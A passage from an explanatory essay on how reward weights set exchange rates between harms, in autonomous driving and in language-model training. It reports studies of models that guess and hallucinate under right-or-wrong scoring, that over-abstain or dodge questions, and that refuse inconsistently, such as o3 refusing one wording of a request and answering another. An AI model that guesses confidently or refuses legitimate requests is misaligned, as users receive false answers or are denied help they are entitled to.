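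Rare harms also lose influence. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show that when each reward is normalised separately, its total signal is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. A harm that occurs in 1 answer in 1,000 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16, and each of those groups supplies the same amount of signal whether the harm is trivial or severe. Their correction gives more weight to rewards that rarely vary, but it still does not account for severity.

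Changing a reward weight may also have little effect on what a model does. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The effect was clear only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learns it first at almost any weight.

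Giving the model the length reward only for correct answers worked better than changing the reward's weight. Under GDPO, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this rule in place, changes to the length weight had a steadier effect.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers understandably tune the weights by trial and error, as the eight teams mentioned earlier did, because so many settings affect the outcome. But behaviour also depends on the algorithm, its settings and the training time, so weights chosen this way partly compensate for these factors.

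Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps, could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and scored a point for each step it wasn't hungry. Each reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

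In one experiment, researchers trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far the algorithm adjusts at each update) and ranked the functions again. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between 0.04 and 0.12. Among 107 reward functions tested with four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained on one reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

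Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen (53%) submitted reward functions that described the wrong task, meaning that the best policy under those rewards did worse than the true best policy in at least some layouts. Most participants had rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant rewarded the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy was to stay by the water and keep drinking.

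Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward function that did substantially better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The experiment involved one simple task with no harms, so it can't show how far tuning shifts accepted risk in a car. It does show that a reward function's good results in one setup may depend on that setup.

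In the left-turn example, tuning could loosen a safety threshold. Suppose that early in training the car crashes in 20% of its attempts, which is above the accepted 16.5%, so it learns to stay still. If the designer then halves the collision penalty, driving averages −0.38 points against −1 for waiting, and the car starts moving. With more training it may crash far less, but the accepted risk stays at 30.5% because the designer chose the penalty to get a poorly trained car moving. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward function, which would make such mismatches common.

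They consider it legitimate to watch the agent in order to adjust shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or to find out that the designer had misunderstood their own goal. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it. The designer can then experiment with the second without changing the level of risk set by the first.

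## How weights trade one kind of harm against another

An agent can't always avoid every harm. A car that swerves to miss a pedestrian may hit a parked van, and its weights determine which it does. The *exchange rate* between two harms is the ratio of their penalties per unit:

$$\text{exchange rate of A in B} = \frac{\text{penalty for one unit of A}}{\text{penalty for one unit of B}}$$

In the lorry example, one collision counts as much as 200 minutes. The weights also set the trade-off between different kinds of collision. If hitting a pedestrian carries twice the penalty of hitting a van, the agent is indifferent between a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 2% chance of hitting a van.

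### Penalties in different units

Liang and colleagues' 2018 reward function deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, 100 for hitting a vehicle and 50 for hitting anything else. Hitting one pedestrian is therefore as bad as hitting one car or two trees. The car also loses 100 points for every time step it spends in the oncoming lane, and there are ten time steps a second. A collision is penalized only once, so one second in the oncoming lane loses 1,000 points, as much as hitting ten pedestrians.

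When someone steps into the road, the oncoming lane may be the best place to go if it is empty. In practice the trade is less lopsided than ten to one, because a collision also ends the drive and forfeits the points for speed. With Liang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour forfeits about 600 points this way, so hitting the pedestrian loses about 700 in total. Discounting shrinks the lane penalty too, but a swerve still loses more points than hitting the pedestrian once it lasts longer than about 1.1 seconds. At 20 kilometres per hour, that time drops to about a third of a second.

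Units can also make the penalty for a harm almost zero. The original reward function for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 times the collision damage. According to Knox and colleagues, damage runs from 0 to 1. If so, wrecking the car cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, and moving fully onto the pavement is penalised as much as 100,000 wrecks. A weight that small would make more sense if the simulator reported damage in much larger units.

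A designer can catch both faults by calculating the total penalty for a typical event from start to finish, instead of comparing the weights as written.

### What a single collision term hides

LeTS-Drive's collision penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), depends on the car's speed v but is the same for a pedestrian as for a wall. The penalty is about 2,300 points for hitting a pedestrian at 1.35 metres per second and 9,500 for hitting a wall at 3 metres per second, so the car should choose hitting the pedestrian for certain over a 25% chance of hitting the wall.

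Speed is a reasonable stand-in for a collision's severity and is easy to measure. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* recommends it partly because collision damage is very hard to calculate outside a simulator. But speed doesn't reflect who gets hurt. Abouelazm and colleagues also scale their collision penalty by speed, from half of a fixed weight when the car is barely moving to all of it at top speed. The penalty for leaving the road is always the full weight. So below top speed, the car loses fewer points for hitting someone than for driving onto an empty verge.

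Li and Okhrin set separate penalties of 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, so hitting two pedestrians counts the same as hitting three vehicles. Many people would object to that rate, but they can see it because the penalties are separate.

Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car itself. Different people bear these losses. The owner pays for a new bumper, for example, while a pedestrian suffers the injury. A designer can set a single collision weight without comparing the two.

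### Official prices for deaths and injuries

Governments compare such harms when they decide whether a safer junction is worth its cost. Many use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) puts the value at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars.

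The figure comes mostly from studies of wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that officials in the 1960s and 1970s valued a life by the victim's lost earnings, which left out most of what people value about staying alive. Economists now estimate how much more employers must pay for riskier jobs, after allowing for other differences between jobs. The department found 15 such studies that used a full census of fatal workplace injuries, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It has since raised the figure in line with prices and real earnings.

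The result depended partly on judgement, because the department left out two studies whose estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, seemed implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. It only works for small risks, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million to die. The value can put a price on a slightly riskier overtaking manoeuvre, but it is little help in deciding whom to hit in an unavoidable crash.

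For injuries, the department uses fractions of the value of a life. Researchers rated each type of injury by how much it reduces the quality of the victim's remaining years and how long the effects last, then averaged the ratings within each level of severity. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the same fractions:

| Injury | Fraction of a death | Number equal to one death |
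|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 1.7 |

The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the toll of illness and injury across countries, rates conditions with *disability weights* that run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Researchers described pairs of imaginary people to tens of thousands of respondents in several countries and asked which person was healthier. The more evenly respondents split, the closer the two conditions are on the scale. To place conditions relative to death, researchers also had respondents compare saving lives with preventing illness. Each weight applies per year, so five years at 0.2 count as one lost year of healthy life. A designer has to account for duration before comparing these weights with the American fractions. The questions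 also didn't measure attitudes to risk, unlike standard gambles, in which people say what chance of death they would accept for a cure.

### A reward function in dollars

Knox and colleagues propose writing the whole driving reward in money. The reward would measure the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects, using people's willingness to pay where an outcome has no market price. They knew of no one who had trained a driving system this way. With every term in dollars, there are no weights left to tune, but the prices now determine how the system trades one kind of harm against another.

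Official figures are enough for a small example. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 per hour in 2024 dollars. The matching 2024 value of a life is $13.7 million. FMCSA estimates that a crash that injures nobody costs about $49,000, including the delay to other traffic. That 2023 figure is for trucks and buses, and the figure for cars would probably be lower.

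In the lorry example, overtaking saves one person two minutes, worth 73 cents. The last column shows the highest probability of each harm that the reward function would accept for that saving, if it were the only harm possible:

| Harm | Price | Equivalent delay for one person | Accepted risk to save two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash without injury | $49,000 | 2,200 hours | 1 in 67,000 |
| Minor injury | $41,100 | 1,900 hours | 1 in 57,000 |
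| Serious injury | $1.44 million | 66,000 hours | 1 in 2 million |
| Death | $13.7 million | 628,000 hours | 1 in 19 million |

A minor injury looks cheaper than a dented car because its price covers only the loss in quality of life. The full cost of a crash that injures someone also includes the damage to the car, medical bills and lost work.

The original weights accepted a collision risk of 1 in 100 for the same two minutes. Published reward functions are also far from the official rates. In LeTS-Drive, hitting a pedestrian at 1.35 metres per second is equivalent to 39 minutes of delay, while a minor injury in the table is equivalent to 1,900 hours. Isele and colleagues' car should accept an extra collision risk of about 1 in 220 to save a second at a junction. At the official rates, the limit would be about 1 in 7 million if each collision caused one minor injury and no other cost. A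 queue of ten cars behind would raise that limit tenfold, but the risk the car should accept under its own reward function would still be about 3,000 times higher.

The official prices are uncertain, but not on that scale. The department tells analysts to repeat their calculations with a high and a low value for a life, and the high one is only about 2.5 times the low one.

Whether the car should set out at all also depends on the value of arriving, which these prices leave out. If a passenger would pay $10 more than the running costs for a 10-kilometre trip, and death were the only possible harm, the car would accept up to a 1 in 1.4 million chance of death on that trip. Other parts of driving are harder to price. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, time in court or prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another.

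### Whose money sets the price

Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people. The department assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, and one study it cites found that the value rises faster than income. A car that valued each person's safety by that person's own willingness to pay would therefore take more risks in poor neighbourhoods.

The department avoids this by using one national value of life for everyone, whatever their age or income. A designer could make the same policy decision. But income would still affect the calculation, because the value of time also depends on who is travelling. The federal figure for truck and business travel is $37.20 per hour. A car that used this figure for work trips would accept 71% more danger to a pedestrian on those trips than when taking the same passenger to the beach. To protect pedestrians equally, the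 car would have to use a single value for time as well as for life.

### Who bears the risk

A sum of prices also leaves out how risk is shared and whether people consented to it. Ten people who each face a 1 in 10 million risk of death count the same as one cyclist who faces 1 in a million. The workers in the wage studies were paid for the danger they faced, but a pedestrian gains nothing when a passenger saves two minutes. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for transport grants (2024) treats the distribution of gains and losses as a separate analysis, and applicants generally can't add its results to the benefit-cost sum.

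Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) designed a path planner for cars that accounts for how risk is distributed among road users, described in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. For each possible path, the planner estimates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It then compares the paths on total risk, the position of the worst-off person, how equally the risk is shared and who is responsible for the danger. It also caps the acceptable risk.

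An equality term can change which manoeuvre a car chooses. In a simplified example, passing close to a cyclist gives the cyclist a 3 in a billion risk of death and the passenger none. Moving over, nearer to oncoming traffic, gives the cyclist a risk of 1 in a billion and the passenger 2.5 in a billion. If the car minimises the sum of the two risks, it passes close, because that total is 3 rather than 3.5. Adding a penalty of w times the difference between the two people's risks changes the totals to 3 + 3w and 3.5 + 1.5w, so the car moves over if w is above one third.

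This seems a clear improvement on a plain sum, since it lets a designer say that the cyclist shouldn't carry the whole risk. But w is still an exchange rate, because it sets how much extra total risk the car accepts to share risk more equally.

### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people would say that no amount of saved time can justify an injury, so the two shouldn't have an exchange rate. A designer can express this by ranking the objectives instead of weighting them. In a strict ranking, which computer scientists call a lexicographic ordering, a lower objective matters only when the options tie on everything above it. *A Review of Reward Functions* recommends a more flexible version, Censi and colleagues' *rulebook*, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. A planner looks for the path that breaks the fewest important rules. The order can come partly or wholly from data.

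Rankings handle Liang and colleagues' problem well. If "don't hit people" outranks "stay in your lane", the car can use an empty oncoming lane for as long as it needs to, and nobody has to calculate a penalty per tenth of a second.

Strict rankings of objectives work badly when the top objective is to minimise risk. Any trip carries some risk of injury, so if safety strictly outranks progress, a self-driving car should never leave its parking space. Designers get round this by setting a threshold below which risk counts as acceptable, or by writing rules that a car can satisfy completely, such as keeping 1.5 metres from cyclists. Both methods still accept some risk, and somebody has to choose the threshold or distance that sets how much. That may be better than choosing a weight, since people can debate a passing distance more easily.

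Abouelazm and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They based their reward function on a rulebook, but moved progress up from its usual place near the bottom because the car might otherwise learn to stay still. They then turned the ranking back into weights, with each level worth a fixed fraction of the one above, so a large gain at one level can again outweigh a small loss at the level above. If that fraction were a half, a full point for keeping to the right speed and position would outweigh a loss of 0.4 points of progress.

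### Exchange rates that change with the level reached

A fixed rate gives the last unit of something the same value as the first, which is often wrong. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward per metre gives both services the same average score, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

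Economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The *Inada conditions* add that the benefit of another unit approaches zero when someone has a great deal and becomes enormous when they have almost nothing. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapted this idea to rewards. Their Inada Reward Transformation replaces a score r with

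$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

where τ is the lowest satisfactory score, β sets the penalty for falling short of it and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value. When γ is 1, the top line becomes the natural logarithm of r − τ + 1.

With the settings that worked best, β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, one more point is worth 2 below the threshold, 1 just above it, 0.5 at a score of 1 and 0.2 at a score of 4. If the designer does not transform a second reward, these values are also the exchange rates between the two rewards. The agent would give up 2 points of the second reward for each point gained on an unacceptable score, but only 0.2 for each point gained on a score that is already good, such as 4.

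The transformation also changes the agent's attitude to risk. An equal chance of scoring +1 or −1 averages 0 before the transformation and −0.65 after it, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a reward transformation on a small language model, applying it to the harmlessness reward but not the helpfulness reward. A larger model compared the answers with those of a model trained on the untransformed sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, it rated the answers from the model trained with the transformation better on harmlessness 75% of the time and on helpfulness 52% of the time, but 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

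Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty below the threshold. Without the flattening above it, the model still won 65% and 60% of the comparisons. With the flattening alone, it won only 7% on helpfulness, because it dodged questions. Flattening should have made dodging less rewarding by reducing the value of extra harmlessness, so the formula doesn't fully predict what training will do.

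The threshold is also hard to choose. A reward model, the network that supplies these scores, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, which indicate how far apart two scores should be but not where zero lies. Adding 3 to every score would make no difference if the scores were simply summed, but under this transformation it would move many unacceptable answers above the threshold and reduce the penalty for making them worse. Maura-Rivero and colleagues picked zero by trying several settings and keeping the one that won most often, so their exchange rates, like most of those in driving, came from trial and error.

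## How language-model training prices errors and harms

A language model facing a hard question can answer and risk being wrong, or it can say that it doesn't know. Isele and colleagues' car had a similar choice at the junction between crossing, which risked a crash, and waiting. The points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer therefore determine how much risk of error is accepted, by the same calculation as for the car.

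### The penalty behind a confidence threshold

Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (saying "I don't know") and −k for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average. This beats the 0 points for abstaining when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty k | Answer if confidence is above | Accepted risk of error |
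|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

The penalty has to grow quickly at the strict end. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% takes a penalty eleven times as large.

Rewarding abstention also changes the threshold. If abstaining earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *k*)/(1 + *k*), so giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and zero for an error also sets it at 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting this reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

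With k = 0 and no reward for abstaining, every guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under right-or-wrong marking a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". With k = 3, the guess would lose almost 3 points on average.

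Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because companies choose and adjust their models to score well on them. Training often has the same flaw directly, since the usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) found that this reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved some of it. But as *TIAR* (2026) points out, a model trained on those scores earns more on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, however hard the questions are. *TIAR* instead gives more points for abstaining when more of the model's attempts fail, and none when half succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions but leaves the threshold at 50%.

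### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including a benchmark's scoring rule in its instructions to the model. A question might come with the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3.

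Stating the penalty for a wrong answer as a number requires someone to choose it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The *Nature* article calls this ranking vague. Any penalty above zero fits it, so under the formula the ranking allows a model to answer at 1% confidence or only at 99%.

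Using one threshold for every question also treats all errors as equally bad. In the *Nature* article's examples, overstating a lift's capacity does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for a benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user. Most users don't state a threshold, so even a model that can follow one needs a default.

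Models don't reliably follow a stated penalty unless they are trained to. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, and raising the penalty made little difference.

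In the *Nature* article, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded better. On 4,326 factual questions, they abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The same experiment shows how the marking scheme can hide an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would score worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

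### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained small models, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 6.25% wrong, and the share it answered correctly fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34% of the problems, which left about 63% correct. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore gave up about seven correct answers for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if an error is more than about seven times as bad as a correct answer is good.

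Large penalties caused the same problem here as they would for a car that has not yet learned to drive. A model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on all of them. With a penalty of 10, a model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of those, but still on more than 95% of the harder ones.

Even a penalty of 1 can be too large for a weak model. *KARL* (2026) finds that with scores of +1, 0 and −1, a model may start abstaining so often early in training that it never recovers. At that stage, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, so training favours abstaining. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse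 mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' case for penalising errors. The formula gives the right threshold for a trained model, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that follows it.

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and the error rate also depends on how people combine the models afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues tried passing each question to the most cautious model first and then, if it abstained, to less cautious ones. This method answered 90% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 queries. The last model in the chain had trained with no penalty and almost always answered, so the share of wrong answers rose to 10%. Leaving that model out reduced the share to 6.9%. The accepted risk in such a chain therefore depends largely on its least cautious model.

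### One model for every threshold

A single model that adjusts to whatever threshold the user states would be more convenient, but early attempts worked poorly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a random threshold in each training question and set the penalty to match, but the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. The abstention rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' single model varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 across their separately trained models.

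*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first failure largely to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which also blunts large penalties for rule-breaking. If half the answers in a group are correct and half are wrong, GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

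Without the division, the advantages are ±1 for a penalty of 1 and ±5 for a penalty of 9, so the model can learn the difference. But questions with very high thresholds then dominate training, so He and colleagues shrink all the scores for a question as its threshold rises. At a 90% threshold, for example, 1 and −9 become 0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged because the ratio is the same. When they shrank the scores fully from the start, the model again failed to tell thresholds apart, so they phased in the shrinking during training.

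This produced a model that follows the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. A larger model almost always met its targets on mathematics, but on a test of obscure facts its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 percentage points.

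That gap limits the whole approach. The penalty sets the confidence at which a model should answer, but an overconfident model will be wrong more often than the penalty was meant to allow. Similarly, Isele and colleagues' car would crash too often if it misjudged the gaps in traffic, even with a perfect reward function.

### Complying with a request that may be harmful

The same arithmetic applies when a model has to decide whether to help with a request that someone could misuse. Suppose that helping a legitimate user earns 1 point, helping someone do harm loses H points and refusing earns 0. If the probability of misuse is m, helping earns (1 − m) − mH on average, so the model should help when

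$$m < \frac{1}{1+H}$$

With H = 99, the accepted risk of misuse is 1%. Companies also want their models to stop refusing reasonable requests. If the reward function deducts 1 point for refusing a legitimate user, the accepted risk rises to 2/(2 + H), or about 2%, even though the penalty for harm stays the same.

A single value of H also sets a single threshold for every kind of misuse. A model trained this way would accept the same 1% chance of helping a shoplifter as of helping someone make a biological weapon. Separate penalties would fix that, but the model would still have to estimate m, often from the wording of the request alone.

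*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable a model's refusals can be. In one example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It fully answered the request phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one phrased more suspiciously.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

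OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the answer instead of the user's intent. In the method's first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which reward models give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

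$$r = h \times s$$

An answer has s = 1 if it fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, s = 0 if it severely violates the policy, and a value in between if it is borderline. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal or offering a safer alternative.

The illustrative scores below show how the product behaves:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
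|---|---|---|---|
| Full details, severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full details, borderline violation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General guidance, no violation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the helpfulness and safety scores were added, a very helpful answer could make up for a severe violation. Multiplying them prevents this because a severe violation has a safety score of zero, which makes the product zero. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the product still lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. In the table, the borderline answer scores higher than the safe one. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, instead puts a separate limit on harm.

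The product also rewards taking a lot of risk when the model can't tell how safe an answer is. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 and a probability p of being a severe violation, and is otherwise perfectly safe. Its average reward is 1 − p. If the safe alternative has a reward of 0.5, the detailed answer has the higher average reward whenever p is below 50%. To lower that threshold to 1 in 1,000, the safe alternative would have to be 99.9% as helpful as the detailed one. Giving safety more weight, such as by squaring the safety score, would make a difference only in borderline cases, because the reward for a severe violation can't go below zero.

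This calculation matters less if the model can predict the safety score well. Both scores depend only on the request and the final answer, and the model learns the policy before this stage, so p may usually be close to 0 or 1. The calculation matters most for borderline requests under the policy, where p is hard to judge.

Safe-completion training seems to work better than training models simply to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arises because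 the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest rating.

People outside OpenAI, who judged safety without seeing the company's policy, reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 beat o3 by wider margins, but the two models differ in many other ways. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Simply counting unsafe answers would not show this drop in severity.

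### Turning choices into rewards

Most requests have no answer key, so developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. To turn these choices into numbers, they usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the better an answer is, the more reliably people choose it. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the probability that someone chooses A is

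$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)). If people choose A half the time, the two rewards are equal. If they choose it 75% of the time, A's reward is 1.1 higher, and at 99% it is 4.6 higher.

These differences work as exchange rates, because training adds up rewards across many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, explain why the rates can be badly wrong. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerously wrong advice. Both improvements win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same value. Training would then treat correcting two spelling mistakes as worth more than correcting one medical error.

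The ranking can even reverse if the medical error is hard to spot. If only 60% of people choose the accurate advice, because the rest don't notice the mistake, its reward is only 0.41 higher than that of the inaccurate advice. A spelling correction that wins 99% of the time raises the reward by 4.6, about eleven times as much. The share of people who choose an answer partly measures how easy the difference is to see, which has little to do with how much harm the error could do.

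In practice, developers don't observe these shares, because preference datasets usually contain only one judgement for each pair of answers. The reward model has to estimate the strength of a preference from similar pairs.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons of this kind, however many it has. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better-written answer to another question. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but want different models, because one cares more about the medical question and the other about the writing. They would make identical choices in every comparison, so any method that uses only those choices must pick the same model for both, and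 one of them gets the wrong model.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary preference training usually goes wrong, and it makes no difference when, for example, one model is better on every prompt. To see whether conflicts between prompts arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits people's choices, went down, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training traded a worse fit on some examples for a better fit on others, without any information about which ones mattered.

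### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on chatbot answers, and annotators reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one high-value example, the better answer explained common data structures and the worse one was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative.

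They then changed DPO so that the difference between two answers' rewards has to match the stated payment. On judgements held back from training, this cut the squared error in predicting payments by 56% compared with ordinary DPO. Some of that reduction may be due to scale, since nothing in ordinary DPO puts rewards on the same scale as the payments.

In a small experiment that tests the idea more directly, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on plain choices. The two methods gave different results in only 48 cases, where training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on choices did so 33% of the time.

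In full training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were modest:

| Measure | Plain choices | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

With the payments, the model got about as many comparisons right overall, but it did better on substance and worse on style. That is the right change if people care more about substance. On Arena-Hard, the relative gain was 55%, but both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten.

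The payments also have weaknesses. Labellers didn't have to hand over any money, and people often say they would pay more than they really would. The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements to everyone. That is plausible for small sums, but doubtful for a mistake that could kill someone. Labellers worked within a fixed budget, which capped the value they could put on avoiding a disaster. They were also valuing a better answer, so the amounts may leave out harm to people who never see the conversation.

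### When annotators disagree

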